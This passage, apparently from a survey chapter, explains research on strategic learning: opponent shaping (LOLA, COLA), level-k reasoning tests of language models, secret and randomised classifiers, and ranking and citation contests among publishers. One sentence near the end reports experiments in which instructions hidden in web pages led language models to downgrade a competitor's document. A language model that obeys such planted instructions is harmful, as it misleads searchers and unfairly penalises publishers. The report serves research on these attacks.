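A side can also anticipate how its opponent will learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for this called LOLA. An ordinary learner changes its strategy to raise its payoff against the opponent's current strategy. A LOLA learner also considers how its own change will affect the opponent's next learning step. It looks only one step ahead, unlike a planner that devises a long scheme against a fixed learning rule.

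Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two sides' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. The learner's step size is δ, and η is the step size that it assumes for the opponent. Writing ∇₁ and ∇₂ for slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, the LOLA step is:

change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is the ordinary step. The second term multiplies how much the opponent's strategy matters to the learner by how much the learner's strategy changes the opponent's next step.

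In the spam game, let p be the probability that the filter inspects text and q the probability that the spam is in the text. The filter's ordinary step is δ(6q − 2), so it inspects text more often if q is above 1/3. LOLA's extra term is 36δη(2/3 − p), which pulls the filter towards its equilibrium probability of 2/3. Moving away from 2/3 might catch more spam now, but the spammer would exploit it in the next step. The spammer's extra term likewise pulls q towards 1/3. If all the step sizes are 0.05, the distance from equilibrium grows by about 4% per round when both sides learn in the ordinary way, and shrinks by about 4% when both use LOLA.

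Foerster and colleagues found the same contrast in repeated matching pennies. Over 50 training runs, LOLA learners reached the equilibrium 98.8% of the time and ordinary learners never did. LOLA also helped in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. LOLA learners averaged −1.06, compared with −1.98 for ordinary learners. In 81% of cases, LOLA learners learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move.

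These learners could read each other's strategies exactly, which a spammer and a filter can't do. In a harder game about collecting coins, LOLA learners cooperated by picking up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to infer each other's strategies from past moves, the rate fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from picking up coins indiscriminately.

LOLA is also inconsistent when both players use it, because each models the other as an ordinary learner. A second-order learner could model its opponent as a LOLA learner, a third-order learner could model a second-order opponent, and so on, much as in level-k reasoning. Foerster and colleagues tried second-order learning in the prisoner's dilemma and found no benefit. Two LOLA learners earned −1.04 each, but when one moved up to second order, it earned −1.17 and the other earned −1.14.

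Adding more levels of reasoning does not always resolve the contradiction. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two players choose numbers x and y and have losses of (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y. With both numbers starting at zero and a step size of 1, an ordinary learner raises its number by 2, a LOLA learner by 6, a second-order learner by 14 and a third-order learner by 30. The steps keep growing with each level, so there is no limit for the two sides to agree on.

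Willi and colleagues instead look directly for a pair of learning rules that each correctly predict the other's step. The first rule must satisfy f₁ = −α∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the two sides' steps, α is the step size and L₁ is the first side's loss. The second must satisfy the matching equation. Their method, COLA, trains two neural networks until both equations approximately hold.

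Consistent rules can be much more stable. In the spam game, LOLA moves away from equilibrium if the step sizes are above 1/6. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent linear rules converge at any step size in a game with the same structure. But the equations can have more than one solution, so the two sides may need to settle on the same one, as with the reflective oracle.

Consistency also doesn't fix LOLA's best-known fault: it can push players away from a good stable outcome. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) explains that each learner presses ahead because it expects the other to give way. Willi and colleagues prove that learners can behave this way even when each predicts the other's step correctly, although researchers had suspected that the mistaken assumption about the opponent was the cause.

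More recent work replaces one-step anticipation with a full model of the opponent. The self-predicting agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* can treat their own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies, such an agent can cooperate because it expects its copy to make the same choice. The only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for both to defect. These agents still need beliefs with a grain of truth. Self-prediction is probably more relevant to two lenders running the same software than to a filter and a spammer, whose goals conflict. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) takes a simpler approach and shows that agents that learn to predict the opponent's next action, and respond to that prediction, eventually play close to an equilibrium.

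### How deeply language models reason about opponents

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models trained to reason before answering often reasoned more steps ahead in these games than typical human subjects, while standard models did worse than people. But guessing games are common in training data, so a model may be reproducing a familiar strategy instead of working one out.

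*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) uses less familiar games to get around this, designed so that each level of reasoning produces a different action. The spam game would not meet that requirement, because a level-0 filter and a level-4 filter both inspect text. In one of the paper's games, five players sit in a ring and earn bonuses for choosing a number 3 below one neighbour's or 7 above the other's. Successive levels choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13 before returning to 20, so a model can't find the answer by subtracting the same amount at each step.

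They tested four models on four games, with opponents at levels 0 to 9. In one condition the model received a description of the opponent's depth. In the other it saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the range across the four models, using the past moves with the least noise:

| Game | Correct when told the opponent's depth | Correct when shown past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Modified money-request game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
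| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which every bidder pays | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Bargaining over a fixed sum | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

When told the opponent's depth, three of the models chose correctly in at least 71% of trials in every game. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the individual best responses right but usually ended one step short at depths beyond 4. An error of one step does little harm in the guessing game but can lose everything in a game that cycles.

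Past moves were much less useful, except in the money-request game. Models did better in trials where they wrote about what the opponent expected of them. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, was right in 21% of those trials and 10% of the others. This difference doesn't show that this reasoning helped, because models may reason this way more often in easier trials.

Depth of reasoning may also change during a contest. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) proposes that language models keep the same level throughout a repeated game, whereas people adjust theirs. If so, an opponent that worked out a model's level could stay one step ahead of it. Watching a few moves isn't enough to identify the level, even with people. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) uses both people's choices and their beliefs about the opponent, and still needs a category for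 those who fit levels 1 and 2 equally well.

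## What each side can observe: secrecy, probing and misleading data

Outside agents can anticipate a platform only if they know something about its system, and most platforms keep at least part of it secret. People usually try anyway. SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company, keeps its algorithm secret, so a crowdsourced project collected samples from the public to reconstruct it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, use this example to show how people facing a hidden rule estimate it from the decisions they can see, then game the estimate.

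### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues study a platform that designs its classifier on the assumption that people will know it, as in Hardt and colleagues' model, but then hides it. Each person sees a sample of other people's features and the decisions they received, fits their own classifier to that sample, and changes their features to get a favorable result from it. The *price of opacity* is the platform's error rate when it hides its classifier, minus its error rate when it publishes the same one.

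The price can be high even if people's estimates are good. Take the earlier bank, whose applicants have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those with 0.6 or more will repay, and nobody will raise their score by more than 0.2. A published threshold of 0.8 makes every decision correct. Now suppose the bank hides the threshold and all applicants make the same guess:

| Applicants' guess | Who raises their score | Qualified people rejected (share of all applicants) |
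|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | true scores from 0.58 to 0.78, who all fail | 20% |
| 0.80 | true scores from 0.60 to 0.80, who all pass | 0% |
| 0.82 | true scores from 0.62 to 0.82, who all pass | 2% |

If applicants guess that the threshold is 0.78, they stop just short of the real one, 0.80, and those already between the two do nothing because they think they qualify. If they guess 0.82, only people just above 0.60 lose out, because they wrongly think they can't get a loan. If half guess 0.78 and half guess 0.82, the average guess is correct, but the bank still rejects 11% of all applicants by mistake.

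In Ghalme and colleagues' model, everyone whose result changes because of secrecy would have passed under the published rule and now fails. Some of these people are unqualified, so failing them corrects mistakes, while failing the others creates new ones. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy creates more mistakes than it corrects if the share of people whose result changes is more than twice the published rule's error rate. Secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the published rule makes, so more than half of the changed results must then be new mistakes.

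Secrecy can also help the same bank. Suppose it sets its threshold at 0.6, without allowing for gaming. If it publishes the threshold, it wrongly accepts the 20% of applicants with true scores between 0.4 and 0.6. If it hides the threshold and everyone guesses 0.58, those applicants raise their scores only to 0.58 and are rejected, so every decision is correct. The price of opacity is then minus 20 percentage points. Secrecy helps here because the bank has no other defence against gaming, whereas with a threshold of 0.8 it relied on qualified people knowing how far to raise their scores.

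The Kenyan experiment also gives secrecy some support, since ordinary rules that participants couldn't see did slightly better than robust rules they could see. But a determined outsider has more time than the week each challenge lasted. Someone who can submit test applications with any score can quickly find a hidden threshold, using the same halving search that the platform used on the spammer, while an ordinary borrower who applies once a year can't. Secrecy may therefore hinder professional fraudsters less than it hinders honest applicants.

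Ghalme and colleagues ran two sets of simulations to measure how much keeping a decision rule secret increases its error. In one set, people had a single, normally distributed feature. Secrecy added about 50 percentage points of error when each person saw only a few decisions. The increase stayed near 30 points once they saw a hundred or more, although their estimates of the rule were by then almost perfect.

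The other experiment used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a site where people lend to each other. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few decisions, and still by about 4 when they saw 4,096, far more than a real applicant could collect. When applicants had few decisions to learn from, about half of the creditworthy people who would have passed under a published rule failed under the hidden one.

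Prosper's data also included a social network, so the researchers could simulate applicants who learned only from their contacts and their contacts' contacts. In the simulation, one user lost a loan they would have got without changing anything. The site had refused all but one of this user's contacts, so the user estimated the rule poorly and changed their features in response. People with few contacts are more likely to make such mistakes. The loan requests and the network were real, but an algorithm generated the applicants' responses, and the "correct" answers were the site's risk ratings, not records of who repaid.

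If a platform knew what people believed about its rule, it could allow for their mistakes, and Ghalme and colleagues prove that it could then learn a good classifier from data. A platform that hides its rule has to guess what people believe, which it would know if it published the rule.

### Randomising instead of hiding

A platform can also publish its whole rule and keep only a random draw secret, as the spam filter does when it uses a mixed strategy. Agents who probe this kind of rule repeatedly learn only the published odds, whereas repeated probing would expose a hidden threshold.

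*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) analyses acceptance rules that are partly random. In one example, half of the population is qualified and has a high score, and the other half is unqualified and has a low score. Raising a low score to a high one costs half of what acceptance is worth. Every fixed rule is right only half the time, because if the platform accepts only high scores, everyone gets one. If the platform instead accepts all high scores and a random half of the low ones, an unqualified person gains nothing by raising their score, because the cost equals the value of the extra 50% chance of acceptance. Everyone then keeps their original score, and 75% of decisions are correct.

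Randomising is useful here because the platform cannot demand a higher score. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, prove that the best randomised classifier is always at least as accurate as the best fixed one, and sometimes more accurate.

With a fixed threshold of 0.8, the bank makes no mistakes, but qualified applicants spend an average of 0.1 per applicant on raising their scores. A lottery could remove this expense. Suppose the chance of a loan rises steadily from zero at a score of 0.5 to certainty at 0.7. Each extra 0.01 then raises the chance by 5 percentage points and costs 0.05, so nobody gains by changing their score. The bank gets 5% of decisions wrong, but qualified applicants spend nothing. Braverman and Garg measure a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend, so the lottery scores 0.95 and the fixed threshold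 0.90. They prove that, if costs meet a few simple conditions, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to change their score.

But the platform has to keep its promise to randomise. In the example with two scores, once everyone has kept their true score, the platform could get every decision right by accepting only the high ones. If people expect it to do that, they will all get high scores, and its accuracy will fall back to 50%. Braverman and Garg prove that every lottery that is more accurate than the best fixed rule gives the platform this incentive to break its promise. The law may also forbid a lender from treating identical applicants differently.

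They suggest giving the platform less precise data as an alternative. In some of their examples, a fixed rule is more accurate when the platform sees only a noisy version of people's features. A regulator can enforce this by restricting the data the platform receives, which is easier than making it ignore data it already has.

### Users who shape their own data

Platforms learn about people mainly by recording their behaviour, and people who know this may behave differently. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, call this *user strategisation*. In their model, the platform commits to a way of turning its beliefs about a user into recommendations, and updates those beliefs by Bayes's rule after each response. A naive user always does what is best at that moment, while a strategic user predicts what the platform will come to believe and chooses the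 behaviour that leads to the best recommendations in the long run.

In a simplified version of the main example from Cen and colleagues, a site offers ten horror films and ten comedies, and assumes that every user likes only horror, only comedy, or everything. One user likes eight of the horror films and five of the comedies. If this user clicks on every film they like, the site concludes that they like everything and recommends all the films equally often. The user then clicks on 65% of recommendations. If the user ignores the comedies, the site recommends only horror, and the user clicks on 80%. The user gets better recommendations and the site gets more clicks. Cen and colleagues prove that strategising in this way never hurts the platform if its interests match the user's and it keeps the same algorithm.

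The trouble starts when the site considers changing the algorithm, for example by dropping violent and crude films. These include five of the horror films the user likes and the five comedies the user dislikes. According to the site's records, the user clicks on three of the five remaining horror films and never clicks on comedies. The site therefore expects the click rate to fall from 80% to 60%, and may abandon the idea. This prediction is wrong because the records show how the user responded to the old algorithm, not what the user liked. After the change, the user would start clicking only on comedies, the site would recommend the five that are left, and the click rate would rise to 100%.

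Cen and colleagues show that such forecasts can be wrong by almost the largest possible margin, even if the new algorithm is nearly identical to the old one and the platform's models can describe almost any behaviour. This is a worst case, since the proof picks the user's preferences and the new algorithm to make the forecast fail. The platform can make its forecasts as accurate as it likes by using fine enough models if users are naive, but adding another model can lower its payoff if they are strategic. A strategic user may rely on the platform misreading their behaviour in a helpful way, and a model that fits the behaviour better can prevent that misreading.

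A platform might respond by secretly recording other signals, such as how long users pause on each post, but this works only until they find out. Cen and colleagues recommend removing the reasons to strategise instead, for example by letting users choose between several feeds or give direct feedback. The film site could ask which comedies the user likes. Cen and colleagues' model assumes that users know exactly how the algorithm works. Few do, although people may still act on a rough idea of it.

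### The music player experiment

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed the results of 657. Each participant had a five-minute warm-up and then a five-minute test, and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random throughout, so differences in the music could not explain differences in behaviour.

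The researchers varied two things at random. They told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the test session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They told the rest nothing about the weighting.

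Participants who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others (standard error 0.7). They also made 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song (standard error 0.97) and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more information about their tastes.

Information about the algorithm also affected participants' behavior. Those told that likes counted for more rated 11.7 songs on average, while those told that listening time counted for more rated 6.4. Compared with participants given no information, the first group gave 2.9 more ratings and the second gave 3.0 fewer. The second group also seemed to vary their listening time more from song to song, but this difference was not statistically significant.

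Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the instructions about listening time never mentioned likes, yet reduced their number. The promise of recommendations included no instructions on how to behave, which makes its effect the more convincing of the two. If people used the information to get better recommendations, it should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. They suggest that people already believe likes are the best way to influence an algorithm.

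In a survey afterwards, one participant reported giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, in order to hear more punk. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts. The researchers estimate that 47% of participants strategise on the platforms they normally use. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the written answers, and its results varied widely across ten attempts. The experiment also couldn't show whether strategising gets people better recommendations.

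### When only one side knows the game

People can also mislead a platform about what they want. The platform's halving search worked on the spammer because the spammer always shifted towards whatever benefited them more at the time. A spammer who planned ahead might shift the other way on purpose.

*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when both sides plan. Two players play the same game many times. Both know which games are possible, but only one knows which game they are in. At the start, each player chooses a learning algorithm, which determines how it will respond to what it observes. The paper looks for Nash equilibria in this choice, where neither player could raise its long-run average payoff by switching to a different algorithm.

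One of their examples works like a negotiation. The informed player can stand firm or yield, and the uninformed player can accept or press for more. The informed player is equally likely to be in a strong or a weak position, and only it knows which. Each cell of the table lists the informed player's payoff in the strong position, then its payoff in the weak position, and then the uninformed player's payoff, which is the same in both.

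| | Uninformed player accepts | Uninformed player presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Informed player stands firm** | 16 or 1; uninformed 1 | 16 or 0; uninformed −32 |
| **Informed player yields** | 2 or 0.9; uninformed 0 | 0 or 0.1; uninformed 2 |

An informed player in a strong position always stands firm, so the uninformed player should accept and earn 1. In a weak position, the informed player would yield if the uninformed player were committed to pressing, because yielding earns it 0.1 instead of 0. The uninformed player would then earn 2. If the uninformed player could tell the two positions apart, it would therefore average 1.5, its Stackelberg value.

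The uninformed player can learn the position only from the informed player's behaviour, since its own payoffs don't reveal it. An informed player in a weak position earns 0.1 if its behaviour reveals the weakness, and 1 if it stands firm and the other player accepts. It would therefore switch to an algorithm that always acts as though its position were strong. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives the uninformed player 1.5, however long the game lasts. By adjusting the payoffs, they get the same result for an uninformed player who starts with a good but imperfect hint about the position.

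The informed player, by contrast, can earn its Stackelberg value in some equilibrium of every game the paper considers. In that equilibrium, it plays the best strategy for a leader in every round, and the other player uses a no-swap-regret algorithm to learn how to respond.

The uninformed player can earn less than its Stackelberg value even if it eventually learns which game it is in. In a slightly larger version of the example, there is an equilibrium in which its own best response eventually reveals the game. It still can't use this knowledge to earn that value, because if it did, the informed player would do better by hiding the information from the start.

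The uninformed player can overcome its disadvantage if it gets information that doesn't depend on the other player's behaviour and that eventually removes all doubt. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that every game then has an equilibrium in which the uninformed player gets its Stackelberg value. A spam filter, for instance, might learn what spam is worth from seized sales records instead of from the spammer's reactions.

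If neither side knows the game at the start, the side with the poorer hint can also catch up, and may even overtake the other. In one example, a player has an action whose payoff is between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other, whatever the opponent does. After playing it once, the player knows which game it is in. The opponent's payoffs are the same in both games, so the opponent learns nothing from them. A platform with a poor initial idea of which kind of spammer it faces could likewise find out quickly if the two kinds cause it very different losses.

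## Outside agents that compete with one another for rank

Publishers compete with one another for the top place in a search result, unlike spammers, who try to beat a filter. In a *ranking game*, the players are publishers, and each one's strategy is the document it puts online. The platform's ranking rule orders the documents for a query. In the simplest version, a publisher scores 1 for every round in which its document ranks first, minus a small penalty for each change it makes. The penalty reflects the work a change takes and the fact that it may pull the document away from what the publisher wanted to say.

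### Copying the winner

Publishers who don't know the ranking rule have to learn from past rankings. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, worked out how they should do this. In their model, each document has a position from 0 to 1, which might represent how often the document repeats the words of the query. As the position increases, the document's score rises to a single peak and then falls. The publishers know this, but they don't know where the peak is.

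Suppose three publishers have documents at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the one at 0.5 ranks first. The peak must then lie between 0.2 and 0.9, since otherwise the document at 0.2 or the one at 0.9 would have ranked first. Raifer and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for every publisher to move to the nearest document that could still be the peak. If positions are multiples of 0.01, the losers move to 0.21 and 0.89, and the winner stays at 0.5. If the same document keeps winning, the losers move closer to it each round.

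This is a *minimax-regret* equilibrium. A publisher's regret is how much more it could have earned if it had known the ranking rule. Each publisher chooses the strategy that minimizes its largest possible regret, given what the others do. Any document that could still be the peak might win every remaining round. The publisher would most regret passing over the nearest of these, because winning with it would have required the least change. This argument does not depend on beliefs about which ranking rules are likely, but it supports small steps towards the winner rather than outright copying.

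Raifer and colleagues then held a competition among 52 students on an information retrieval course. It covered 31 queries, mostly commercial ones such as "used car parts", and ran for eight rounds. Each student competed for three queries, usually against four others. Students wrote texts of up to 150 words, saw the ranked documents after each round, and earned course credit for ranking high. They could borrow passages from one another, but an exact duplicate was ranked last. They did not know the ranking rule, which combined 25 measures of a document.

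Documents that lost at first and won later had gradually become more like the previous winners, for example in how many of the query's words they contained. This happened whether they started above or below the winner on a given measure. Most students never held first place for more than three rounds in a row.

The researchers also trained a classifier to pick the next winner from the losers of the previous round, using how each document had changed and how closely it resembled the last winner. It was right about 75% of the time, compared with 24% for random guesses, although it had no information about the ranking rule. But it was applied only to rounds in which the lead changed, and it was given the new documents, so it predicted how the platform would rank them rather than what the students would write.

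The documents became less relevant to the queries over the eight rounds, probably not only because of competition. From the second round, half of a document's score depended on how much it differed from a sample text given to all the students, and some students made their documents differ by adding irrelevant material.

### Ranking rules that let publishers settle

The ranking rule determines whether publishers ever stop rewriting their documents. Suppose two publishers compete for one query and both know the rule. Each starts with a document that it likes but that matches the query poorly. Each can move its document any fraction x of the way to a perfect match, which lowers its payoff by 0.6x². The total exposure for the query is worth 1.

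If the closer document gets all the exposure, each publisher wants its document to be slightly closer than the other's. Once one publisher reaches a perfect match, the other can at best tie, which would gain it 0.5 and lose it 0.6, so it returns to its original document. The leader can then move back to a document only slightly closer than that original. The other publisher overtakes it, and the race starts again.

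Now suppose the rule divides the exposure. Each publisher gets half, plus half the difference between the other document's distance from the query and its own. A document that moves a fraction x of the way to the query ends up at a distance of (1 − x)². The gain from moving closer no longer depends on where the other document is. Both publishers go about 45% of the way and stop. The searcher gets a stable result, but a worse match than at the height of the race.

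Researchers usually study such contests through *better-response dynamics*, in which publishers take turns making any change that raises their own payoff. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work proved these changes eventually stop under linear rules like the one that divides the exposure.

In some models, publishers' choices also settle when the platform ranks documents by their probability of being relevant, the principle behind most search methods. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proves this for its model, but the result does not apply to the race above, where publishers pay for their changes and can overtake each other by tiny amounts.

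Ranking by relevance can also serve users badly in the long run, even though it gives them the best order for the documents that exist today. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben-Basat et al., 2017) proves that adding some randomness to the ranking sometimes serves users better once authors have responded to it.

### Several queries at once

Most publishers want the same page to rank for several queries. *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky and Raiber, 2024) models a document as a set of shares, one for each query, that add up to at most 100%. A document's score for a query rises with that query's share up to a peak and then falls. A publisher's payoff is the number of queries for which it ranks first, and publishers that tie for first split the win.

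In their example, two publishers compete for three queries and the peak is at 50%. They take turns making a best response:

| Move | Publisher A's shares | Publisher B's shares | Result for the publisher that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30, 40, 0 | 20, 30, 50 | – |
| B moves | 30, 40, 0 | 40, 50, 10 | wins all three queries |
| A moves | 50, 30, 20 | 40, 50, 10 | wins queries 1 and 3 |
| B moves | 50, 30, 20 | 0, 40, 30 | wins queries 2 and 3 |

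The last row is the same as the first, except that the two publishers have swapped roles, and so have queries 1 and 3. The same three moves can follow with these roles reversed, which brings both publishers back to where they started.

This game does have an equilibrium, in which both publishers write documents with shares of 50, 50 and 0. A publisher that puts 1% into the third query wins it outright but has to fall behind on one of the others, so it gains half a win and loses half a win. The publishers in the table never reach this equilibrium, although each always makes a best response.

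Nachimovsky and Raiber prove that with two publishers and m queries, where m is at least 3, an equilibrium exists only if the peak is at or below 1/(m − 1), so none exists if the peak is above 50%. Low peaks help because one document can then cover nearly all the queries well. More publishers also help, and an equilibrium always exists if there are at least as many publishers as queries. These results cover only equilibria in which publishers do not randomise.

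The platform can sometimes create an equilibrium by publishing a document of its own. Suppose the peak is at 60%, and the platform adds a document with a 60% share for the third query and nothing for the other two. Publisher A can then write 60, 40, 0 and publisher B 40, 60, 0, and each wins one query. To tie with the platform on the third query, A would have to devote 60% of its document to it. The remaining 40% would only tie with B on the first query, leaving A with two half wins instead of one full win. The same holds for B, so neither publisher can gain by moving. *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (2024) uses the same model to study how a platform can stabilise a market by adding documents.

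Nachimovsky and Raiber also ran four competitions in which 84 students tried to rank highly for three versions of the same query over ten rounds. Students again made their documents more like earlier winning documents, but unlike in the single-query competition, winners also kept changing their own. This may be because a student who had won one query was still trying to win the other two.

How often a winning document came first for all three queries depended on the ranking method. About two-thirds did when the platform combined several measures of a document, but fewer than 9% did when it used the language model BERT alone. Students who could use AI writing tools copied less from earlier documents than those who couldn't.

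### Rewarding variety

Copying makes search results repetitive, so a platform may want to reward documents that add something new. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses two common ways of doing this when publishers know the ranking rule. Both methods fill the list from the top, at each step choosing the document that best combines relevance and variety.

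One ranking method favours documents that cover aspects of the query which higher-ranked documents have neglected. Suppose half of the people who search for a phone want to know its price and half want to know its colours. Reinman and colleagues prove that every publisher then does best by writing a page exactly midway between the two, whatever the others do. The game therefore reaches an equilibrium in which all the documents are identical, which the method was supposed to prevent. If more searchers want one aspect than the other, the game may have no equilibrium, as in their example with three publishers and a 75% to 25% split.

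The other method penalises similarity to higher-ranked documents. Publishers gain nothing by copying, because their payoff depends on how much new information the document gives the searcher. An equilibrium always exists with two publishers, and their documents differ, but there may be none with three. The platform then gets varied documents, but publishers constantly rewrite them.

Reinman and colleagues then designed a ranking method that always has an equilibrium. It gives each place to the document that would be most useful there, given the documents above it. It measures usefulness in the same way as the publishers' payoffs. In equilibrium, one publisher writes the best document for first place, another writes the best document for second place given the first, and so on. No publisher can gain by changing its document. If usefulness depends on novelty, the documents also differ. The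 guarantee holds only if publishers' payoffs match the platform's measure of usefulness, which is probably not true of sites that earn money from clicks.

### Language models as publishers

Competitions among students are slow to run, and researchers need a new one for each ranking method they want to test. Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, built a simulator that replaces the students with language models. Each model receives the query, its current document and some recent rankings, then rewrites the document.

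The models also made their documents more like the winning ones, and their documents were more alike than those of students in a similar competition. After seven rounds with four players, students had an average of 3.8 different documents per query, compared with 3.75 or 3.6 for models, depending on the prompt. The models were more evenly matched. The best student for each query won about 66% of the rounds on average, while the best model won about 35%.

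Over 30 rounds, the models changed their documents less and less. When all five players used Google's Gemma 2, only about half of the documents in each round were distinct by the end. Telling models not to copy preserved more variety, but the top documents were usually somewhat less relevant and of lower quality. The choice of language model affected the competition more than the choice of ranking method. However, all the players in a competition used the same model and differed only in an assigned persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor, so the results probably exaggerate how similar documents would become on the real Web.

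A publisher can also train a model specifically to win. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, did this using only the order in which a ranking method placed documents, without access to its scores or its code. They compared two sources of training data:

- In the static version, a model rewrote one document five times, and the researchers trained it to prefer the highest-ranked rewrite to the lowest-ranked one.
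- In the dynamic version, five copies of the model competed with one another for 30 rounds, and the researchers trained the model on the best and worst documents from each round.

They then entered the trained model in new competitions against untrained rivals based on other models. With equal chances, each of the five players would win 20% of the rounds. A small Mistral model won 29% after static training and 60% after dynamic training. Evidently, knowing what the ranking method rewards is not enough, and practising against opponents who adapt helps. But Llama gained nothing from dynamic training in these competitions, winning 24% of the rounds, the same as its best untrained competitor. The trained models' advantage also shrank during the competition, as the untrained ones moved towards the same highly relevant documents.

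Language models increasingly also write queries and rank results, so a publisher may rank higher if it uses the same model as the platform. In *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025) found that models were better at promoting their documents when the platform ranked with the same language model than with a different one.

Mismatches between queries and rankers can affect searchers too. On a scale where 100 means the best possible top result, a ranker called Contriever scored 92.2 on human-written documents when it had also selected the queries, and 90.5 when Llama had written them. With a mix of human-written and machine-written documents, the scores fell to 89.8 and 88.2. These differences are small, partly because nearly all the documents were relevant.

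### Competing for citations in generated answers

When a search engine writes an answer instead of listing pages, publishers compete to be among its cited sources. Dekel and colleagues model documents and questions as points in a space. The platform's answer lies between the average of the documents it uses and the platform's prior knowledge. Each publisher wants a large share of the citations but loses something by moving away from its original document. Publishers try to move closer to the answer, which, unlike a search query, shifts when they change their documents.

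Dekel and colleagues compare three ways of dividing the citations:

| Rule | What they prove | Simulations with five publishers, all used in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The closest document gets everything | there may be no equilibrium | publishers rarely settled |
| Shares fall smoothly with distance (softmax) | publishers may never settle | publishers always settled |
| Shares fall in a straight line with distance | publishers always settle if the answer uses every document | publishers always settled |

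The proof for the straight-line rule relies on a quantity called a *potential*, which changes by exactly as much as a publisher's payoff whenever that publisher makes a change. The potential has an upper limit, so publishers eventually run out of changes that gain them more than some minimum amount. The proof fails if the platform uses only the few documents closest to the question, as many real systems do, because a small change can then push a document into or out of the answer.

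Stability did not necessarily benefit users. In most of the simulations, giving all the citations to the closest document produced the most relevant answers and citations, even though publishers kept rewriting. Publishers did worse under this rule because they had to move far from what they originally wanted to write. But when the platform relied entirely on publishers' documents and added no knowledge of its own, the same rule produced less relevant answers than the other two rules. The simulations modeled documents as points moving in a two-dimensional space, so they give little indication of how large these effects would be with real text.

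In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) used real text to test popular advice on how to get cited. They rewrote product descriptions, news articles and other documents with nine tactics, such as adding statistics, citing sources or using a more authoritative tone. Two small language models from 2024 then answered questions or recommended products using these documents.

Most tactics had little effect. With GPT-4o mini, only 3 of the 54 combinations of tactic and subject area significantly improved a document's position among the citations, and with Claude 3.5 Haiku none did. The best tactic, placing a summary at the top of the document, moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average. Putting the original document first in the material that GPT-4o mini read moved it up by 2.77 places. Publishers who want citations may therefore gain more from ranking well in the search that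 supplies the documents than from using these tactics.

Even the tactics that worked lost their value as more publishers adopted them. Puerto and colleagues increased the number of adopters from one document in ten to all ten, for the two best tactics in retail and video games. The average gain per adopter fell steadily towards zero, partly because documents in a list can't all move up. The platform didn't adapt here, unlike in the example from Zhu and colleagues, where a popular keyword loses its value because the platform learns to discount it.

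When a tactic takes effort and its benefits cancel out once everyone uses it, publishers are worse off overall, though any one of them might still lose rank by giving it up. Publishers who could coordinate might agree not to use it. The problem is worse when publishers can attack one another. Puerto and colleagues cite experiments by Fredrik Nestaas, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr, who hid instructions in web pages to make language models downgrade a competitor. These attacks lead to a prisoner's dilemma in which attacking a competitor is equivalent to defecting.

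### When the platform changes its ranking

The platform does not redesign its ranking in response to publishers' behavior in any of these studies. Reinman and colleagues and Dekel and colleagues look for a good rule in advance, which is the problem of a leader who can commit to a rule. Raifer and colleagues changed their rule once, in the second round, but never retrained it on the documents that students wrote to satisfy it. If they had, measures on which the losers had copied the winners would have been less useful for identifying better documents, and the platform might have given more weight to other measures.

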